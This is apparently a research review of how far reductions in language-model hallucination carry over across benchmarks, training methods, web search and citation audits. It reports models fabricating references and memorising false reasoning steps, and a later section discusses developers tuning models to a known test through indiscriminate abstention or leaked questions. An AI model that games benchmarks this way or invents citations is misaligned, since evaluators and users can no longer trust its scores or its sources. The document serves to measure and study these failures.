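On the short questions, the improvement came almost entirely from declining to answer. The trained 8B model declined 55% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its share of correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original model's on both sets, so training had not erased facts or added many new ones.

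In the biographies, the model made far fewer claims on average (13.6, down from 30.0) but nearly as many correct ones (8.6, down from 8.8). This is useful evidence about longer answers, where a model can leave out a doubtful detail without declining the whole request.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. Chen and colleagues also rewarded the 8B model for the share of its claims that the web pages supported. This lowered its average error rate on the two short-answer sets from 60.6% to 42.3%, compared with 27.6% for the binary reward, and made its responses vaguer. A reward for general quality, as judged by another model, raised the average share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

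This is the most persuasive of the three studies on transfer because the move from chat prompts to exam questions is a fairly large shift. However, Chen and colleagues do not report hallucination rates before and after training for prompts like those in training, so one cannot calculate a transfer ratio. They also stopped training if performance dropped by more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks. These included versions of PopQA and GPQA that required an answer, so those two sets had some influence on which version of the model they kept. Finally, the short-answer prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" when unsure, an instruction that few users give.

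### Is there one internal signal of what a model knows?

CASAL depends on activations that separate known from unknown questions across topics. There is good evidence that such signals exist. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), found internal features that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. They also built the data set that Yang and colleagues later used as EntityQA. According to Altinisik and colleagues, this work showed that the features causally affect whether a model hallucinates or declines to answer.

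Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. The circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous paper he did not write. This error matters for citations because people often ask for references on well-known topics or by well-known authors.

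Other work suggests that the signals depend more on the kind of data. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong. The probes worked on the kind of data they were trained on but carried over poorly to other data sets. This is compatible with the finding of Ferrando and colleagues, who studied whether a model recognises a name, because a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer.

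Tests in 2026 mostly support the more cautious view. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared several hallucination detectors that read a model's internal states, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two main methods averaged about 0.88 on one benchmark across twelve model architectures, but five others were close to chance on every set of texts. On legal texts, every method scored about 0.5. Detectors also transferred poorly from one set of texts to another, which *PARALLAX* attributes to signals specific to each set.

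A detector can also fail on new data because its cut-off is wrong, even if its signal is sound. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a question comes with enough information to answer it. A probe trained on one data set wrongly abstained on 27% of the answerable questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Training on two data sets, with no more examples in total, reduced this to 10%. The probe's built-in cut-off then did as well on HellaSwag as a recalibrated one. This task differs from recalling facts, but the result suggests that varied training data could improve transfer without a better signal.

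Even a reliable signal of hallucination may be hard to use for correcting it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucination but that steering the activations had no measurable effect. This seems at odds with CASAL, which relies on steering. Overall, the evidence suggests that the signal for unfamiliar names generalises fairly well, while the signal for wrong answers about familiar things generalises much less.

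### Abstaining when a question has no answer

Several studies instead train models to abstain on questions that nobody could answer as posed. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about particular dates. Some questions had no valid answer, such as who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, since she had divorced in 1965. Reinforcement learning made a small model better at spotting such questions than fine-tuning on written examples did, but Zhou and colleagues warn that both methods risk making a model overconfident.

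This skill may not extend to facts that a model lacks. The model earned 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question and up to 2 for a correct answer to an answerable one. On an answerable question, abstaining and a completely wrong guess both earned nothing, so the reward gave no incentive to abstain merely because the model lacked the answer. The model had to learn to detect whether the text it was given supported an answer, which is a different skill from detecting which facts it lacks.

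Other results on teaching models to abstain are also mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports from earlier work that abstention taught by fine-tuning on example instructions has generalised poorly across subjects, and that further fine-tuning can erode it. *PhantomBench* cites evidence that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. A model that has learned to abstain could therefore become worse at it after its developer trains it for something else.

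### How training can add fabrications

Training can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. The people were fictional, so the researchers could control exactly what the model had seen. They first taught the model, usually Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to it. They set aside half of the 2,000 known people for testing.

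Dang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to answer questions, in one version using only examples about known people. In other versions, they replaced all the examples for one type of fact, such as birth years, with examples about unknown people. Accuracy on that type of fact about the test people fell by more than half, even though the model had already learned those facts. Accuracy also fell on the other three types and on real questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers call these lost answers hallucinations because the model now answers incorrectly where it used to answer correctly.

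The damage was worst when every example of a type was new to the model, even if there were few of them. Mixing in known examples of the same type reduced it. Errors spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks that shared 89% of their wording with the original task but had a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks that had the same meaning but shared only 62% of the wording. The model's attention to the person's name in the question had also decreased, which would explain why similar phrasing triggered wrong answers about other people.

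These experiments suggest that teaching a model the facts it lacks might increase its errors elsewhere. The transfer ratio could then be negative, whereas theory puts it at zero for arbitrary facts. Dang and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to save known facts for the last 20% of the training examples. Accuracy on the invented people then came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions was slightly higher than that model's.

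Reinforcement learning can add fabrications in another way. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, point out that this also rewards any false statements in the reasoning. In their example, a model writes that Mount Everest might be in Arizona, rejects the idea and gives the right answer. Training then reinforces the whole response, including the suggestion about Arizona.

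In one experiment, researchers trained six open models on TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of stories and articles. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made each one an option in a multiple-choice question. Later versions of the models chose these false statements an average of 4.83 percentage points more often. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points.

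The models memorised false statements that they had retracted almost as strongly as those they had not. Memorisation was stronger for harder questions. The training method compares each response with others to the same question, so when only a few are correct, it reinforces each of those more strongly, including any errors in it. When the options included "none of the above", the rate at which the models chose it fell by an average of 7.23 points after training had rewarded the false statement. A penalty for drifting from the original model, similar to the one Chen and colleagues used, reduced the memorisation only slightly.

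Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking a false statement from a list differs from volunteering it, but they also found that the models had become more likely to generate these statements. More seriously, an ordinary held-out test could miss the problem. The models' accuracy on held-out questions improved during training, while the new errors concerned particular statements that a test would catch only if it included questions about them. There could be many such errors, since roughly 27% to 55% of the models' reasoning sentences contained false statements.

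### How far the tests reach

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest, which Dang and colleagues used as a check, had 32 billion. A larger model knows more, so the facts it lacks tend to be more obscure, and it may also be better at judging what it knows. The results show that transfer is possible in small models, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much would occur in a leading model. Results may not carry over even between models of similar size, since Llama-3.1-8B differed from the other models in the VeriFY study.

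The test questions also resemble the training questions more than the names of the data sets suggest. CASAL and VeriFY both used TriviaQA for training, and all their language tests used short questions with a single correct answer. Moving from trivia to songs and films changes the topic but hardly the task. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) covers more subjects, with 20 data sets that include medical interviews and moral dilemmas. But its test prompts repeat the training instructions word for word, including a sentence that states how much an abstention is worth. Good results could therefore depend on a prompt that ordinary users would never write.

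Separate data sets can also overlap, since two trivia collections may ask for the same fact in different words. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) guards against this more strictly by keeping all variants of a question together in either the training set or the test set. It trains models on a single unanswerable question and tests them on mathematics, history and graduate-level science. This is a demanding test of transfer, but it again uses unanswerable questions rather than questions about facts a model has not learned.

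These experiments almost never test requests for citations. None of the tests of CASAL, VeriFY or the binary reward asked a model for a list of references, the task that citation audits examine. A request for references on a familiar subject contains few cues that the model lacks the specific titles, so a signal based on recognising names might not help. The best response is also often partial, such as listing only the two papers the model is sure of, but CASAL and VeriFY teach a model either to answer a question or to decline it. The biographies in Chen and colleagues' study are the closest match, because the trained model learned to drop doubtful claims and keep nearly all the correct ones. No one has tested whether it would do the same with a list of papers.

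## What happens when the same models take different factual benchmarks

The training experiments used small models because outside researchers cannot retrain the leading commercial ones. But researchers can test a commercial model on several benchmarks and compare the results. If a developer has made a model fabricate less in general, the improvement should show up on tests with other questions, formats and graders. One model can have a hallucination rate of 1% on one test and 87% on another. These comparisons are less controlled than experiments because the tests differ in several ways at once, but they cover the models people actually use.

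### How the main tests work

Most factual benchmarks consist of short questions with a single correct answer. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA this way because short answers are quick to grade, and its 4,326 questions keep scores fairly stable from run to run. They also required answers that do not change over time. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a filtered and corrected set of 1,000 questions. It tests only what a model has stored in its parameters, so models take it without search or other tools. The FACTS Parametric test, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data.

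AA-Omniscience also uses short questions without tools, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Besides the conditional hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero, meaning that they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

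HalluLens has separate tasks for short answers, longer answers and questions about things that do not exist. Its short-answer task, PreciseWikiQA, draws on Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues describe it as similar to SimpleQA, but SimpleQA's questions are fixed and HalluLens generates new ones for each evaluation.

For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half concern papers with 5 to 30. A typical medical question asks a model to discuss the role of a class of cancer drugs according to authoritative guidelines. After the model replies, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then another, so each conversation has three rounds. Every question comes with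 an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

An automated judge picks five claims from each response and looks for the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The second check can catch errors that the first would miss. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions were deliberately written to avoid it.

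For coding, the judge instead looks at the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if it includes an invented package, import or function. HalluHard's average therefore mixes three claim-level rates with one response-level rate. To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten responses. The judge's labels matched theirs on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content checks. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content checks. This is decent agreement, although the sample is small and came only from the research questions.

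HalluHard also defines hallucination more strictly than usual. It counts a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the claims were false. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would misinform a user.

### From short answers to long ones

OpenAI's results for two pairs of models, tested without web browsing, offer evidence on whether gains on short questions extend to long answers. The long-answer tests were LongFact, in which models write detailed accounts of concepts or particular objects, and FActScore, in which they write biographies. The table compares the results on these tests with the same models' results on SimpleQA, which uses short questions.

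| Test | Rate | o3 → gpt-5-thinking | Reduction | o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | wrong ÷ all questions | 46% → 40% | 13% | 75% → 26% | 65% |
| LongFact-Concepts | false ÷ all claims | 5.9% → 1.1% | 81% | 2.3% → 0.9% | 61% |
| LongFact-Objects | false ÷ all claims | 7.9% → 1.4% | 82% | 9.6% → 1.8% | 81% |
| FActScore | false ÷ all claims | 24.2% → 3.7% | 85% | 37.7% → 3.7% | 90% |

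For the larger pair, the three long-answer tests showed reductions of 81% to 85%, so any one of them would have predicted the other two well. SimpleQA would have been a poor predictor, since it showed a reduction of just 13%. For the smaller pair, SimpleQA showed a 65% reduction, roughly in line with the long-answer results.

One likely reason is that a model can leave a doubtful date out of a biography, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for that date. The newer model in the larger pair may have improved mainly at leaving out doubtful details. The rates also measure different things, so they do not give a reliable transfer ratio. Still, the direction is encouraging because the newer model in both pairs had a lower rate on all four tests.

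GPT-5-thinking did much worse on HalluHard. Without web search, it had a hallucination rate of 46.9% on legal cases, 83.8% on medical guidelines and 87.3% on research questions. Its 1.1% rate on LongFact was also measured per claim, so the difference is not due to counting claims on one benchmark and responses on the other. HalluHard notes that long-answer tests usually cover subjects that many websites describe in detail, whereas its own questions ask for specialised knowledge and a source that supports each claim. HalluHard did not test o3, so its results cannot show whether GPT-5-thinking's improvement over o3 carried over to this harder task.

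### A reversal, and how much of it comes from scoring

On an early 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the original AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the third-lowest conditional hallucination rate, at 25% with reasoning turned off. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate of 81%. On HalluHard, the order reversed. Haiku averaged 79.5%, one of the worst results in the study, while GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8%. GPT-5 without thinking also did better than Haiku, at 71.8%, so the reversal does not depend on which version of GPT-5 is compared.

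The two benchmarks treat abstention differently, so comparing their rates can make it look as if Haiku's caution did not transfer at all. On AA-Omniscience, every abstention lowers the conditional rate. On HalluHard, a response that declines to answer contains no claims to check, so it doesn't change the rate. HalluHard measures the share of a model's claims that fail, and the closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

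Converting a conditional rate to an error rate requires the model's accuracy, because the error rate is (1 − accuracy) × conditional rate. For GPT-5, this is 0.61 × 0.81, or 49%. Jackson and colleagues place Haiku among the models with lower knowledge and higher reliability. The table shows the error rate that Haiku's 25% conditional rate would give at three possible levels of accuracy, ignoring partly correct answers.

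| Model | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Error rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 10% (assumed) | 25% | 23% | 69% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% (assumed) | 25% | 21% | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 25% (assumed) | 25% | 19% | 43% |

Haiku has a much lower error rate than GPT-5 at any level of accuracy, because its error rate cannot exceed 25%. Switching from the conditional rate to the error rate therefore does not change the ranking on AA-Omniscience. The last column, which counts only the claims a model makes, is less favourable to Haiku. If Haiku answered about 16% of the questions correctly, its answers were as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's, and below that they were more likely to be wrong. At or below that level, a large part of the reversal would come from the scoring, because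 Haiku would lose its advantage once abstaining no longer counted in its favour.

Scoring probably does not explain the whole difference. Haiku did worse than GPT-5-thinking in all four areas of HalluHard, by anywhere from 6 points on research questions to 21 on coding. If the two were level on short answers, something about the longer task made Haiku's claims less reliable than GPT-5-thinking's.

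In 2026, people online discussed a similar reversal between GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They cited AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 48% for Fable 5, with the order reversed on HalluHard. The HalluHard paper tested neither model, so this reversal should be treated as unconfirmed, but differences in scoring could easily produce it. The AA-Omniscience rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly. If GLM-5.2 answered 30% of all questions correctly, it would answer 0.70 × 0.28, or about 20%, wrongly. Fable 5 would have a lower error rate across all questions if it answered more than about 59% correctly. It would need only about 42% correct to have a smaller share of errors among the answers it gave. Fable 5 could therefore be more reliable when it answers, despite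 its AA-Omniscience rate being 20 points higher.

*z.ai's open source GLM-5 achieves record low hallucination rate* (2026), an article about an earlier model in the series, confuses these measures. It bases its headline on GLM-5's net score of −1, a gain of 35 points over its predecessor. A net score of −1 could mean 30 right answers and 31 wrong ones per 100 questions, a conditional rate of 44%, or 10 right and 11 wrong, a conditional rate of 12%. The net score was not a record either, since three models had already scored above zero. The 35-point gain was large, but the article gives no reason to expect a similar gain on other kinds of question. The HalluHard paper reports a rate of 77.1% for GLM-4.7, the previous model, but has no result for GLM-5.

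### What the task and the length of the conversation add

Fan and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring. They wrote 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. Half of the art and research questions were about obscure but real works, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the other half used the same wording but were about works that do not exist.

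The models abstained far more often on these short questions than in the long answers. This is probably the most direct evidence that abstention depends on the form of the request. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for a single fact about a paper may not do so when it has to write several paragraphs with references. AA-Omniscience tests only short questions, so a low hallucination rate on it is weak evidence about long answers with references.

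The models also did better on works that did not exist than on obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while a little-known paper leaves just enough to trigger a guess. This fits the earlier finding that models have a fairly general signal for unfamiliar names and a weaker one for missing facts about familiar names. A benchmark of made-up names could therefore overstate how well a model handles the real but obscure subjects that specialists ask about.

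The kind of task seems to matter more than the length of the conversation, at least over three rounds. On questions that needed citations, hallucination rates rose in later rounds, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Only 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first response appeared again later, so simple repetition can explain only part of the rise. In coding, the rate fell from round to round because conversations began with a broad request and narrowed to a particular function or bug. Many real conversations are much longer than three rounds, so the effect could be larger in practice.

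Reasoning affects hallucination rates unevenly across models. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort levels tested. For DeepSeek's models, turning reasoning on made no meaningful difference to the average rate. Longer reasoning tended to produce more detailed answers with more references, which gave the models more opportunities to make errors. Since the reasoning setting can change a model's rate by 20 points, more than the gap between many competing models, anyone comparing two benchmarks has to check that both used the same setting.

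Improvements between successive models extended across subjects. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, both without thinking, the hallucination rate fell by 12% on legal cases, 13% on research questions, 22% on medical guidelines and 27% on coding. A developer that measured only coding would have expected about twice the improvement that appeared on legal and research questions.

### Whether web search solves the problem

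GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, according to figures that Fan and colleagues cite. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little left to improve. On biographies, OpenAI reported that browsing lowered GPT-5-thinking's rate of false claims from 3.7% to 1.0%, and o3's from 24.2% to 5.7%.

Fan and colleagues dispute the conclusion that search therefore removes hallucination. They tested two models on HalluHard with and without it.

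| Area | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search lowered the average hallucination rate by 29% for GPT-5.2 and by half for Opus 4.5. The two increases in the table, on legal cases for one model and coding for the other, are small enough that they could be due to chance. Even with search, about 30% of the better model's claims or coding responses were marked as hallucinations.

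The two sides of this dispute mostly measure different things. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Search is good at finding real papers. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. The models often found the right paper but attributed claims to it that it did not contain.

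Part of the cause is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have been describing them from a title and a snippet. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedias more often and research papers less often than GPT-5.2, which Fan and colleagues think explains much of the difference between them. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore partly reflect its use of sources that are easier to read. A better tool for opening documents could reduce these errors without any change to the model, so the early 2026 figures may not apply to systems with better access to full text.

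A reduction in hallucination measured with search on depends on how much of the answer a search result contains. A SimpleQA answer is usually one name or date, which a snippet can supply, but a claim about a paper's method may require the whole paper.

### The newer version of AA-Omniscience

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its test with a new 3,000-question version. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. The company warns against comparing scores between the versions.

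Different models lead on different measures in the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium reasoning effort, has the lowest conditional rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. Fable 5.2 must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on, or only partly answered, the other 9%. Its conditional rate is therefore roughly 57%, or 12 of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

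The gap between 57% and 4% is smaller, but still real, when errors are counted over all questions. Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100, and Gemini 4 Carbon gave at most 4. Gemini 4 Carbon also answered fewer questions correctly, at most about 66%, given that no model outside the Fable 5.2 family scored above 64. A user who can check answers might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong, while one who cannot might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, which gives fewer answers but makes hardly any errors.

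Very small models also appear near the top of the conditional ranking. LFM3-1.7B is third on the new version, with a rate of 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B was first on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 1%. Models of this size store relatively few facts, so they probably got these rates by declining nearly every question. On HalluHard, where declining a question gets no credit, the smaller GPT-5 models did worse than the larger ones. The rate was 85.1% for the nano version, 75.9% for the mini and 71.8% for the standard model.

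It is not yet clear whether Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% would carry over to long answers with citations. The HalluHard paper covers only the previous generation, in which Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 61.9%.

Changes to the test can also look like changes in the models. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. If the tester removes 40 easy questions that the model answered correctly, its error rate rises from 20% to 33% and its net score falls from 40 to 0. Its conditional rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes right answers. A change of grader can also affect scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that marks AA-Omniscience answers and updated all its published scores. It described the effect on its overall index as small, usually less than a point, but a rate from July and one from September still came from different graders.

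### Leaked questions and tuning to a known test

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews earlier audits that found test questions leaking into training data at rates of 1% to 45% across popular question-answering benchmarks, and reports that the problem has grown over time. Developers try to filter these questions out, usually by searching for matching text, but reworded or translated questions can get through and still raise scores.

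Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions. They might train it to decline short factual questions of the kind the test uses, or keep whichever version scores best. They have a reason to do this for AA-Omniscience, because it counts towards Artificial Analysis's widely followed Intelligence Index. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the conditional rate makes up another 5%.

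With this combination, a very knowledgeable model can score slightly lower after learning another answer, even though it makes no more mistakes. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions gets 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21), or 10.04 points, from the two parts. If it learned the answer to one of the questions on which it had abstained, it would get 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20), or 10.00 points.

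Leakage and tuning affect the rates differently. The table is based on a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. In the second row, the model has memorised a random 45% of the questions, the highest share in the audits. In the third, its developer has instead made it withhold half of its answers at random.

| Case | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Conditional rate | Wrong among answers given |
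|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| 45% of questions memorised | 67 | 22 | 11 | 22% | 67% | 25% |
| Half of answers withheld at random | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 25% | 50% |

The error rate falls by about half in both cases, although neither model has become better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. Memorised answers do not affect the conditional rate, so leakage is unlikely to explain very low figures such as Gemini 4 Carbon's. Indiscriminate caution, however, lowers that rate sharply. Only the last column reveals such caution, and leakage can distort that column.

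Newly generated questions, such as those in HalluLens, are the most obvious protection against leakage, but the facts they cover may not be new to the model. HalluLens draws on Wikipedia, which most developers use for training, so it tests recall of material the model has probably seen in training. Its code is also public, so a developer could use it to generate thousands of practice questions in the same style. A good result on new questions therefore rules out memorised test items but not training for the format.

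*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* uses events that happened after the training of every model it evaluates. This suits its subject, reasoning about an unfolding geopolitical crisis, because the models receive information as it becomes available. For factual recall without tools, such questions can test only whether a model abstains, since the answers aren't in its training data.

SimpleQA Verified, which corrects some answers in the original SimpleQA, offers another check for memorisation. A model that knows a subject should agree with the corrected answers, while one that has memorised the original may reproduce its mistakes. About 3% of the original's reference answers are probably wrong, so a score close to 100% on the original would also be suspicious.

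As a simpler safeguard, Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The company had just removed the questions it published with the first version, and models had had little or no chance to see the new public ones, so the comparison was not much of a test for leakage. It does show that the public questions are about as hard as the private ones, so if a future model does noticeably better on the public set, leakage or tuning would be the likely cause.

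## Audits of invented citations

HalluHard checks references as one part of grading long answers, while other researchers focus on the references. Some ask a chatbot for references and look each one up, which gives a fabrication rate for a known model and prompt. Others search court filings and published papers for citations to works that do not exist, which shows how much fabrication users fail to catch but not how often any model fabricates.

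### Three ways a citation can fail

A trivia question usually has one short answer, but a reference has several parts that must all belong to the same work: a title, authors, a year, a journal or publisher, and often an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a document). If a model had a 95% chance of getting each of seven parts right, and the errors were independent, about 70% of its references would be fully correct.

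References are also easy to fabricate because they follow a fixed pattern. A model that has generated a plausible title can always add a journal, a year and page numbers. Users often ask for a set number of references too. If a user asks for 20 and the model can correctly cite only 12 relevant papers, it has to list fewer than 20 or invent eight.

A citation can fail because the work does not exist, because the citation gets some of the work's details wrong, or because a real and correctly described work does not support the claim attached to it. An example of the third failure is citing a trial conducted only in adults as evidence about children.

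Auditors differ in how they distinguish an invented work from a real one with wrong details. Suppose a reference has a slightly wrong title and the wrong year. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, would call it real but inaccurate, because they required only a near match on title and authors. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, could call it hallucinated, because they applied that label whenever two of the title, first author and year were wrong.

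Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted five kinds of error into excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5, equipped with search tools, to find them (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). It caught every non-existent case, 97.1% of citations that led to a different case from the one named, 84.0% of misrepresented cases and 82.6% of misquotations. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A developer who added an automatic lookup could therefore remove most invented works on any subject the database covered, but many unsupported claims would remain.

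### The early audits

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 subjects typical of first-year university courses, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the economic effects of Brexit. Each prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. The researchers searched several databases for every reference and, if they could not find it, browsed the cited journal issue.

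The share of references that did not exist fell from 55% for GPT-3.5 (222 references) to 18% for GPT-4 (414 references), a relative reduction of 67%. Among references to real works, the share with a substantive error fell from 43% to 24%.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of work. The invented share fell from 73% to 18% for journal articles and from 23% to 8% for books, but it was 70% for book chapters with both models. This last figure is imprecise because there were only 33 chapters in all. Because GPT-4 also gave nearly twice as many references per review, the average number of invented references per review fell by only 39%, from 2.9 to 1.8, which is a smaller improvement than the fall in the overall invented share suggests.

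Chelli and colleagues tested the same two models that July on a more specialised task. They gave each model the study selection criteria from 11 published reviews of treatments for shoulder injuries and asked for randomised trials that met those criteria. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its 139 references and GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its 119. Google's Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, invented 91.4%.

In Chelli and colleagues' audit, the rate of invented references fell by 11 percentage points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a relative reduction of only 28%. The margin of error is about as large as the drop, so the drop could be due to chance. If the course subjects were the benchmark and the shoulder reviews were the unseen prompts, the transfer ratio would be about 0.4. This figure is very rough, because the two audits defined an invented reference differently and the shoulder audit was small.

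The prompt asked only for randomised trials, but they made up just 39% of GPT-3.5's real references and 49% of GPT-4's. An audit that checks only whether a work exists would count the other real references as successes.

### Audits of newer models

How well known a subject is can matter as much as the choice of model. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They chose three conditions that receive different amounts of research and public attention: major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). For each condition, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments.

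| Condition | General overview, invented | Specialised review, invented | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

Overall, 35 of the 176 references (20%) did not exist. The rate was 6% for depression but nearly five times as high for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, so a developer who tested only questions about depression would have underestimated the rate for the other two conditions. This difference would be expected if models invent more references when their training data mention the relevant works less often. The effect of a narrower request is less clear, since it raised the rate for binge eating disorder but not for body dysmorphic disorder.

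Each combination had only one response, so the results are less certain than the number of references suggests. The quality of references within a response may be correlated, but the statistical tests treated them as independent. Still, the gap between depression and the other two conditions (4 of 68 references against 31 of 108) is large.

Linardon and colleagues also found that a working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Among the references to real works, 45% had at least one error, most often in the DOI.

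A larger audit tested a newer system that could search the web. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic surgeons' guidelines into questions. Five people each entered all 70 into ChatGPT, which determined when to search. It returned 2,736 references, of which 7.1% did not exist or were missing from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Only 49% were correct in all seven details checked.

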